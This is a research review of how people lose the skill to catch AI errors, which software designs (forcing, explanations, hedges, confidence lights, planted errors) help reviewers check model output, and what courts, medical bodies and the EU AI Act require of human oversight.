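Because of this feedback, a sensible decision to stop checking can do damage after the reason for it no longer applies. Suppose the model's error rate is 1% for two years. She sensibly stops checking, and her skill fades until she would catch only 40% of errors. Then a change in tax law raises the error rate to 4%. With her old skill, she would check every letter, at a total cost of £1,400 per 100 letters. With her reduced skill, checking them all would cost £2,200, so she is better off leaving them unchecked and accepting £2,000 of losses, which is £600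 more than the total with her old skill.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models how people lose the ability to catch errors. It traces the worry to Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that automation removes the ordinary work that prepares operators for emergencies. It also cites research on airline pilots, who retained their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires.

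Experiments with AI have mostly tested the first step of the loop, which is whether people do a task worse on their own after AI has helped them with it.

### A month of checking news with a chatbot

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed people who used a chatbot to judge news. The MIT Media Lab team recruited 105 adults in the United States and Britain, of whom 67 remained after dropouts and failed attention checks.

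Participants took part in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they first judged alone whether four headline-image pairs were real or fake. Two were real and two were AI-generated. They then discussed the same pairs with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which could search the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged the pairs again. Finally, they judged new pairs alone.

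The chatbot raised people's accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they were using it. But their accuracy on the new pairs they judged alone immediately afterwards was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Nearly all of the decline was on fakes, where accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks.

If people had lost the skill itself, they should also have done worse at the start of each session, before the chatbot had helped them. Their accuracy at that point fell by 6.8 points over the month, which could be chance (95% confidence interval −15.3 to +1.7). The interval is also too wide to show that they kept the skill. Rani and colleagues think that short-term dependence or tiredness explains at least part of the larger fall. The pattern on fakes fits that explanation, because a fake looks real until somebody examines it closely enough to find a flaw.

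The study had no group that did the same tasks without a chatbot, so it can't rule out that people got bored over the month. The researchers also removed six of their original 55 items because the chatbot had misclassified them. Participants therefore had few chatbot errors to catch, and the experiment tested how well they spotted fake news rather than how well they supervised the model.

Some participants seem to have misjudged what they were learning. The researchers classified 27% as becoming more confident that the AI was teaching them, while the accuracy of the group as a whole fell. These categories are loose, though, since the paper uses the same participant's comments to illustrate both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

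The chatbot's style may have mattered. Danry told MIT News, in *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, that AIs that "tell" are more likely to foster reliance than those that "ask". Guiding questions from the chatbot correlated with better unaided detection of fakes afterwards (r = 0.29, p = 0.047), but the researchers looked at 21 kinds of conversational move, so one result this weak could easily be chance.

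People may also do worse without AI because they stop trying sooner. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. Those who had received AI help performed significantly worse without it and were more likely to give up. People who give up score low whatever their ability, so a fall in unaided performance doesn't prove that they have lost a skill.

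### Programmers learning a new tool

Beginners who rely on a language model may never acquire the skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a collection of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Although new to Trio, more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, using instructions and web search. Half of them, chosen at random, also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. All participants then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

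Programmers who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower, or about 15% of the marks (p = 0.01). Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% with the assistant and 67% without it. The assistant group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code, the skill most relevant to checking a model's work. Programmers without the assistant ran into a median of three errors during the task, compared with one for those who had it, and Shen and Tamkin think that fixing these errors helped them learn.

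The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted the assistant's users into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
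| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly fix or verify their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the first three groups averaged about 69%, roughly the same as programmers without the assistant. The other 12 averaged about 33%. Effort alone didn't explain the difference, because people who typed out the assistant's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it, and those who kept asking the assistant to fix their code took longest and learned least.

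This suggests that people can use a model and still learn, but the groups are tiny and participants chose their own methods. Programmers who ask about concepts may already be better learners, in which case they might have scored even higher without the assistant. Participants were also paid a flat fee, had no lasting reason to learn Trio, and took the quiz straight after a task of about half an hour, so the quiz can't show what happens to a junior programmer over a year.

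Studies of other learners have produced mixed results. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a field experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Students given an unrestricted chatbot scored 48% higher on maths practice but 17% lower in a later exam than students who had never had AI. An AI tutor designed to make students work through the problems raised practice scores by 127% and did not lower exam scores.

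*Task Expansion with Generative AI* (Brosch, Langer and colleagues, 2026) studied 673 IT apprentices in Germany, some of whom were randomly chosen to receive AI. It raised their productivity by 26 to 31 percentage points on tasks beyond their training, without reducing how well they understood the tasks immediately afterwards. *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers* (Wiles, Krayer and colleagues) found in a trial with 573 consultants that ChatGPT helped people do data science outside their expertise, but found no evidence that they could answer technical questions any better once it was gone. These consultants hadn't lost an ability, but they could now produce work that they were poorly equipped to check.

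### Doctors who got used to AI

The best-known evidence that experts get worse is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). The AI, which was not a language model, marked possible growths on the screen while doctors examined the bowel with a camera.

The study covered 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. From late 2021, the centres switched the AI on for some days and off for others. In the three months before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

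A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the AI from the effects of everything else that changed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the extra workload could have lowered detection. The patients also differed. The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they had no record of how long doctors spent looking.

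Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, no more than before they started using it. This would be consistent with adenomas becoming rarer among the patients, doctors becoming more tired, or the AI making up for about half of the skill the doctors had lost.

Doctors found about six advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per 100 examinations in both periods. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) treats the lack of a significant decline as hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But doctors found only about 90 of these growths across the two periods, so the study could easily have missed a moderate decline.

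Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of 27 years' experience to lose a skill. Osmani suggests they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues themselves also suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it. That would make the Polish result an example of unwillingness, despite the word "deskilling" in the paper's title.

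A Norwegian trial supports this reading. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

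| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse afterwards than before. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, but the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Their result doesn't rule out a lasting loss. The margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, and the less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout the trial, which could have hidden a decline.

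Skills may fade over longer periods. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues. The accountants had spent more than a decade using an automated system that did not use AI. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### Why surveys can't settle it

Surveys often find that people who use AI heavily think less critically, but this doesn't show that AI weakened their thinking. People who dislike effortful thinking may use AI more, and tight deadlines at work could cause both heavy AI use and less critical thinking. Lee and colleagues' survey of knowledge workers has the same limitation. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reviews the evidence and also concludes that such studies don't establish a decline in skill.

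Repeated surveys provide only weak evidence about whether people lose the ability to catch errors. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), confidence in verifying answers to difficult problems fell from 85.7% to 68.1% over three survey rounds. The paper interprets this as skill erosion, but people may instead have become more realistic about their ability after seeing AI make mistakes.

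A direct test would give some workers, chosen at random, a model for a year, then have all the workers check the same model output with planted errors and compare how many each group caught. None of the studies above did this.

### Does it matter if the tool is always there?

Losing a skill often matters little if a reliable tool is available to replace it. Satellite navigation has weakened people's sense of direction, but most people still get where they are going. Similarly, if a doctor finds more cancers with AI than she ever did alone, her patients are better off even if she would now struggle without it. But if the AI is off every other day, she needs to be able to work without it.

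The argument fails when people need the skill to supervise the tool. An accountant who has forgotten the tax rules can't find a mistake in a model's advice by asking the same model. A second model might catch the mistake, unless it makes the same one. The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use certain AI systems to assign oversight to competent people, but those people's competence may depend on doing work that the system now does.

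Supervisors don't need every skill they used to have. Shen and Tamkin expect that remembering exact code syntax will matter less, but that reading code and diagnosing errors will still matter. Beginners are a greater concern than experts because an expert can relearn what she once knew. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that people who rely on agents from the start may never develop the knowledge they need to take over when an agent fails.

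Whether a skill is worth maintaining depends on how often people will need it. Suppose the accountant stays in practice by checking ten letters in every 100 while the model's error rate is 1%. Each check costs £10 and saves £4 on average, so practice costs a net £60 per 100 letters. When the error rate rises to 4%, her skill saves £600 per 100 letters. Practice therefore pays for itself if more than about one letter in 11 comes from such a period. This assumes that ten letters are enough to keep her skill up and that she notices when the model gets worse, since otherwise she won't go back to checking every letter.

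## Which designs get people to check?

A reviewer who has kept her skills still has to use them, and the software's design can affect whether she does. A good design gets people to reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. It also can't be so slow or annoying that people turn it off.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing makes people think about a problem before they can accept a machine's answer. For example, the software may hide its answer until the user has given their own, or until a set time has passed. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with a simulated AI before ChatGPT existed. The 199 participants saw photographs of meals and chose an ingredient to replace in each, to cut carbohydrates while keeping the taste similar. The AI suggested replacements and explained them, but for a quarter of the meals it overlooked the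 ingredient with the most carbohydrates.

When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion chose the ingredient it named 64% of the time and the right one 8% of the time. With forcing, people chose the AI's ingredient 48% of the time and the right one 27% of the time. People with no AI chose the right ingredient for 49% of the same meals, so forcing recovered a little less than half of the lost accuracy.

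Across all the meals, people chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. This implies that when the AI was right, they did slightly worse with forcing (about 67% instead of 72%). That 5-point loss could easily be chance, but if it is real, forcing improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five.

Participants found the forced versions more complex. People who liked a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a company that chose a design by user ratings might pick the less safe one. On the hardest measure, choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement, the forced versions significantly helped only people who enjoy effortful thinking. In the puzzle experiments, these people were already less likely to adopt a wrong answer.

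Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI advice. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing may have worsened automation bias. It also mentions alert fatigue among physicians, who stop responding to warnings that appear too often.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had produced for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Before giving their verdict, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, others had to say what would happen if a step were different, and some had to do both. A control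 group did neither.

People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans and did not find the work more demanding. They did significantly better than the "what if" group, which accepted the most, but not significantly better than the control group. Participants still rated the "what if" questions as more helpful.

Deciding first can be a disadvantage when the model is usually right. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 doctors in the United States the written cases that Goh and colleagues had used. A customised version of GPT-4 gave its opinion either before or after the doctors gave theirs. Doctors who decided first scored 75% before they saw the model's opinion and 82% afterwards. Those who saw it first scored 85%.

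The 3-point difference between the two groups could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). They were also about a minute faster per case, but this difference was statistically significant only when the researchers excluded six people who hadn't followed the instructions.

The trial is weak evidence against deciding first as a safeguard, because the researchers planted no errors and the model alone scored 87%. Doctors gained by letting the model influence them, and deciding first is meant to weaken that influence. Zhi and colleagues also found that starting without the model made people's essays worse when they were in a hurry. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend adding friction only at critical decision points, which makes sense given these drawbacks. For example, a hospital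 might require doctors to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the model's, but not to draft every routine letter before using the model.

### Explaining the answer

Explanations seem to help people check an answer only if following them is easier than solving the problem. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when this was true. A worked sum meets that condition, but a fluent paragraph about why a diagnosis fits may not.

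The form of the explanation also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without a model. The other groups saw either GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of its five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or its step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

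| What radiologists saw | Accuracy of the model's first diagnosis | Radiologists' gain over no model | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors notice a model's errors, but their results only partly support this. Doctors who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses less often than those who saw the lists, but about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. The reasoning may have helped more by persuading doctors to accept right answers.

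Some of the gain came from better advice. GPT-4 was wrong in 4 of the 20 cases when asked to reason step by step, compared with 5 when it gave only a diagnosis and 7 when it gave a list, judged by the first item. The reasoning group still did better after the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct. But when they looked only at cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. That comparison excluded many of the cases where the format could have mattered most.

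The result for lists is surprising because doctors use such lists themselves to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early. In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was further down the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other diagnoses. They add that lists may still be appropriate for more accurate models.

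### Putting the evidence beside the answer

Few people open the sources that a chatbot links to. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put the sources in the same window instead. They gave 208 people eight claims to assess, such as one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, an AI system gave a verdict and a confidence percentage. Participants could click to see the two documents it had used before choosing either to use the verdict or to do more research.

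Almost two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim and only three never opened any, whereas 10% to 28% of people clicked on links in the earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite. Participants used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, so they distinguished the two fairly well.

Adding a written explanation reduced the share of people who opened everything from 83% to between 55% and 57%, but didn't significantly change how often they used wrong verdicts. The explanations may therefore have saved people some reading without causing more errors. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reviews earlier work and likewise reports that explanations and sources can both make people less willing to ask follow-up questions, although sources can help them reject wrong answers.

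The experiment probably overstates how much people would read at work, because participants had up to five minutes for each claim and their only task was to judge the system. Everybody had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents improved their decisions. The drawback was that people declined to use about a quarter of the correct verdicts. That is reasonable if doing more research is easy, but it might not be for a journalist on a deadline.

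Participants also judged the documents by appearance. The researchers had removed the source names, and some participants treated statistics as a sign of quality. An irrelevant document full of statistics might so reassure them, much as invented references raised trust in Li and Aral's search experiment.

### Saying "I'm not sure"

A model can also tell users when it is uncertain. Kim, Liao and colleagues tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), an influential early study in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from an imaginary AI search engine, and half of those answers were wrong. For some participants, half of the answers began with words such as "I'm not sure, but". The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was right.

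| What participants saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| Unhedged answer from an AI that sometimes hedged | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| Hedged answer from the same AI | 89.2% | 52.0% |

When the AI hedged in the first person, people's overall accuracy rose from 63.9% to 72.8%, which was no better than the 74.2% they achieved with no AI. The hedging also made people less willing to use the system in future. Impersonal hedges, such as "it's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

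People were better at rejecting wrong unhedged answers if the AI sometimes hedged than if it never did, though these estimates come from separate analyses. The table shows no sign that seeing the AI hedge made people trust its unhedged answers more, whereas readers trusted unlabelled headlines more when others had warnings.

OpenAI warned in 2023 that cautious wording can itself build trust, and that users might pay less attention to it over time. Kim and colleagues' experiment had only eight questions, so it can't rule out either problem. People who see a hedge at the start of every chatbot answer for a year may learn to skip it.

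Newer evidence suggests that people respond to a system's stated certainty even when it is useless. Warren and colleagues set their system's stated certainty high or low regardless of whether its verdict was right. Participants used 62.6% of high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of low-certainty ones. Stated certainty can improve decisions if it is accurate, but people may follow it just as readily if it isn't.

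### A traffic light for medical advice

After measuring how wrong advice affects doctors, Qazi's group in Lahore tested a way to reduce the harm. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, posted June 2026) reports the trial. Seventy-two doctors with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation for each. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations.

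Some of the doctors, chosen at random, also received a nudge. It consisted of a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical tests and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. The rating was the average of ratings from three language models made by different companies. The other doctors saw only the recommendations.

Doctors who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three faulty cases, the nudge raised scores on those by about 15 points. In the group's earlier trial, planted errors lowered the average by 14 points, so the nudge may have prevented about half of the harm. The comparison is rough because the two trials used different models and no group in the new one had entirely sound advice.

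A reminder and a coloured light take seconds to read, so the nudge should take less time than making doctors write down their own diagnosis first. But the researchers tested the reminder and the light together, so either might account for most of the gain. An average over six cases also can't show whether the light made doctors reject some sound recommendations.

### What if the light is wrong?

According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the light turns red when the three models' average confidence in a recommendation is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy. It turns orange when the average is higher but under 100%, and green only when all three models' confidence is 100%. Green should therefore be rare, which limits false reassurance. But if most recommendations are orange, doctors may learn to ignore orange.

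One of the three raters was GPT-5.1, the model that also gave the advice. This may have mattered little in the trial, because the researchers had planted the errors, but in a clinic GPT-5.1 would have to rate its own mistakes. If its usual accuracy is 90% and it gives its own wrong diagnosis a rating of 99%, ratings of 95% and 80% from the other two models still produce an average of 91%, so the light is orange despite the 80% rating. All three models could also give the same wrong diagnosis a high rating.

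An imperfect light can leave doctors catching fewer errors if they stop checking when it isn't red. A doctor who catches half of all errors without a light might catch 90% of the errors it flags but stop checking everything else. She would then catch 72% of all errors if the light flags 80% of them, but only 36% if it flags 40%. The light has to flag more than about 56% of errors for her to catch more than she did without it. A false red light could also lead her to abandon a correct diagnosis or order an unnecessary test.

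The trial suggests that doctors respond usefully to a light when half of the recommendations are faulty. A hospital would need to know how often the light turns red for the model's own errors. It could measure this without involving doctors by running the three models on old cases where the diagnosis is now certain.

### Disclaimers and critiques

The easiest design to add is a general disclaimer. Microsoft's *Types of AI harm*, a guide for its product designers, tells them to always display the words "AI-generated content may be incorrect. Check for accuracy." The guide also says users can easily miss a disclaimer, and recommends linking clearly to sources and slowing people down a little before they act. Under Microsoft's scoring system, a product with a very low score for preventing overreliance fails no matter how well it does otherwise.

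A disclaimer that appears on every answer can't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. At best, it makes them a little more suspicious of every answer. The employee at Meta who followed an agent's bad advice had seen such a disclaimer. The accuracy reminder in the Lahore trial resembles a disclaimer but includes a number, which doctors can at least use to judge how much suspicion is reasonable.

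In Everett and colleagues' trial, the software critiqued the doctor's diagnoses by comparing them with the model's, pointing out where they disagreed and listing evidence for and against each one. Both groups that used the model received this critique, so the trial can't show how much the critique helped. Among doctors who decided before seeing the model's analysis, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they saw it and fell in 8%.

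The model also seems to have repeated the doctors' conclusions. In a sample of 58 cases, its supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor went first, but in only 3% when the model did. A doctor could easily mistake this repetition for a second opinion. Software could prevent this by having the model record its analysis before it receives the doctor's, even if the doctor doesn't see the model's analysis until afterwards.

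Critiques may work better when they are phrased as questions. According to *Is That Clear?*, questions designed to make people reason about a model's answer can help them recognise flawed claims. Ghosh and colleagues' results suggest that developers should test these questions before using them, since plausible ones can fail.

### Planting errors at work

Employers can also plant errors, as researchers do. Airport X-ray machines already do a version of this by occasionally showing screeners a weapon that isn't in the bag. A law firm could insert an invented case into some drafts, record whether the reviewing lawyer removes it, and tell her the result straight away.

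The main benefit of planted errors may be the instant feedback. In the puzzle experiments, instant feedback combined with payment helped people reject wrong answers. Reviewers also encounter errors more often, which should raise their detection rate. If a model gets 1% of letters wrong and the firm plants errors in another 4%, reviewers encounter five times as many.

However, a firm needs many planted errors to learn much about one person. If a reviewer catches 12 out of 20, her true detection rate could plausibly be from 39% to 78%. The errors must also resemble the model's own, since a reviewer who is good at spotting invented cases may still miss a real case that the model has misdescribed. Reviewers may resent the tests, and before the document goes out, the firm has to remove every planted error they missed.

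### Does automated checking replace human judgement?

Another option is to have software check everything and send people only the cases it can't settle. The argument for this is that people do badly when they have to check everything. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, for example, so replacing routine approval prompts may lose little real oversight.

Suppose 1,000 outputs contain 40 errors. An automated checker passes 900 of them and sends a reviewer the other 100, which contain 30 of the errors. Almost a third of the outputs she reads now contain an error, instead of one in 25, and she can spend ten times as long on each. If she catches 80% of the errors she sees, 16 get through, including the 10 that the checker passed. If she had read all 1,000 quickly and caught half the errors, 20 would have got through.

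The first objection to it is that nobody will look for the 10 errors that the checker passed. People may also treat anything that has passed as approved, which moves automation bias from the model to the checker. The reviewer no longer sees the easy cases, which beginners may need to learn what a normal output looks like. She receives the cases that were hardest for the software, and they may be hard for her too.

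Automated checks can preserve a lawyer's judgement or replace it, depending on what they check. Whether a case exists is a question of fact, and a program that searches a legal database can answer it more reliably than a tired lawyer. She then has more time to consider whether the case supports her argument. If a second model assesses that too, and she sees only the citations it rejects, she signs a brief without having judged most of its citations herself.

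Firms can limit this loss by also sending reviewers a random sample of what the checker passed, without saying which items those are. This keeps reviewers in practice and may reveal errors that the checker tends to miss. The sample needs to be fairly large. In the example above, a sample of 50 of the 900 passed outputs has only about a 43% chance of including any of the 10 remaining errors. Planting errors before the checker runs is more efficient, because the firm can count how many the checker passes and how many of the flagged ones the reviewer misses.

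## What do employers, courts and regulators require, and does it work?

Software can prompt people to check a model's output, but somebody still has to be responsible for checking it. Most rules give that responsibility to whoever signs or approves the output.

### What lawyers and doctors have to do

Even before language models existed, US federal courts required people to check what they filed. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing, including people who represent themselves, certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their claims.

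Some judges have added requirements for AI. In 2023 Judge Brantley Starr in Texas required lawyers to certify either that they would not use generative AI to draft filings or that a person would check anything it drafted against a legal database or printed law reports. The federal appeals court that covers Texas proposed a similar certificate but dropped it in 2024. A certificate adds little legally, because a lawyer who cites a case without looking it up may already have broken Rule 11. It could still work as a reminder, but nobody appears to have compared filings in courts that require one with filings in courts that don't.

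The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) lets lawyers decide how much to check a tool's output based on the tool and the task, and they may check less if they have good experience with the tool. That is reasonable when the experience is long enough to establish a low error rate, but the opinion sets no minimum, and a run of good results also makes people complacent. The opinion also lets lawyers who bill by the hour charge clients for the time they spend reviewing a draft.

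In June 2025 the High Court in London ruled on two cases that involved false citations. Dame Victoria Sharp wrote that guidance alone was insufficient, and that managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers must take practical steps to ensure that lawyers follow it. She said the court would ask about those steps in future cases.

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, similarly advised in 2024 that doctors who use AI are responsible for how they respond to its recommendations. In practice, a doctor should be able to give her own reasons for following or rejecting a suggested diagnosis. The American Medical Association wants developers to accept liability when autonomous diagnostic systems fail, but this wouldn't cover a tool that drafts notes for a doctor to sign, because such a tool isn't autonomous.

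Moëll and Sand Aronsson (2025), in *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, propose that hospitals require verification of AI output and set stricter rules for riskier uses. In one of their hypothetical cases, a rushed junior doctor skims an AI-written discharge summary and signs it. The summary lists a drug that the patient should have stopped taking, and the patient is readmitted. A general rule to verify summaries might not have prevented this, because the doctor could have believed that skimming was enough. A rule to compare the drug list with the prescribing record would have made clear what she had to check.

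The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a voluntary *Generative AI Profile* in 2024, with more than 200 suggested actions for organisations. It covers both automation bias and unjustified aversion to AI. One suggestion is to verify the sources and citations in a system's output before deploying the system and while monitoring it afterwards. The profile carries no penalties, so its effect depends on whether companies adopt it or customers and regulators insist on it.

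### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility between providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them at work. Its oversight rules cover only "high-risk" systems. The European Commission has estimated that these make up 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, contrasts a system that ranks job applicants with a chatbot that answers employees' general questions. The rules are meant for uses like ranking applicants, but a lawyer who drafts a brief with an ordinary chatbot would usually fall outside them.

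The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design each high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities. The Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

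None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026.

| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy, for all AI systems | 2 February 2025 | In force, but weaker since July 2026 |
| Oversight of listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
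| Oversight of AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Most systems on the market before the relevant date will be exempt from the oversight duties unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the matching part of the Act. According to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025), the bodies writing the standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes and gave Brussels more time.

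The EU has weakened its AI literacy duty, which applies to every organisation that uses AI at work, including a law firm whose staff use a chatbot. Organisations used to have to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they only have to take measures to support its development. They don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level, so a short course might be enough. EU lawmakers said the stricter duty was a burden, particularly for smaller companies.

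### Can a law make people aware of their own bias?

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They argue that it is wrong to place the duty on providers, or at least on providers alone. Providers control the interface and the instructions, but deployers control workload, training and working conditions, which also affect automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think deployers plausibly have a similar duty under Article 26, although that article doesn't mention the bias.

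Providers could also treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice. Laux and Ruschemeier reject that reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. But a regulator would struggle to prove that oversight was ineffective, because awareness is a state of mind and a single bad decision can't show that a reviewer was biased. Experts would probably have to examine the reviewer's working conditions and records such as time stamps. A log of her approving 300 job rejections at four seconds each would be strong evidence.

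Often nobody can say what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider promises that it will select members of every group at least 80% as often as members of the most successful group. The system picks four of ten men and three of ten women, so it selects women 75% as often as men. A manager who approves the list may be relying on the system too much, or she may have sensibly approved it because one more woman would have made the rates equal.

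The Act could also push people towards underreliance. It mentions only the bias towards trusting machines, so a cautious provider might design its system so that reviewers reject more output, including correct output. The deployer and the people affected by the decisions would bear the consequences of those mistakes.

### Does naming a reviewer secure a review?

Companies often assume that appointing someone to oversee a system is enough. IAPP reports that some teams point to an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, says that too many people see oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once a person reviews its decisions.

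Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, makes the fullest case against this assumption. He surveyed 41 policies and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by a machine, but an agency can get around that restriction by having an official approve everything. Others leave the final decision to a person's discretion. The most demanding require "meaningful" oversight, usually by someone who can override the algorithm, understands it and considers other information.

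Green argues that people can't reliably do what any of these policies expect. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. When American judges overrode algorithms that scored defendants' risk, they often did so to detain people whom the algorithm had recommended releasing. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green acknowledges that staff at a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania did better, overriding many of an algorithm's errors.

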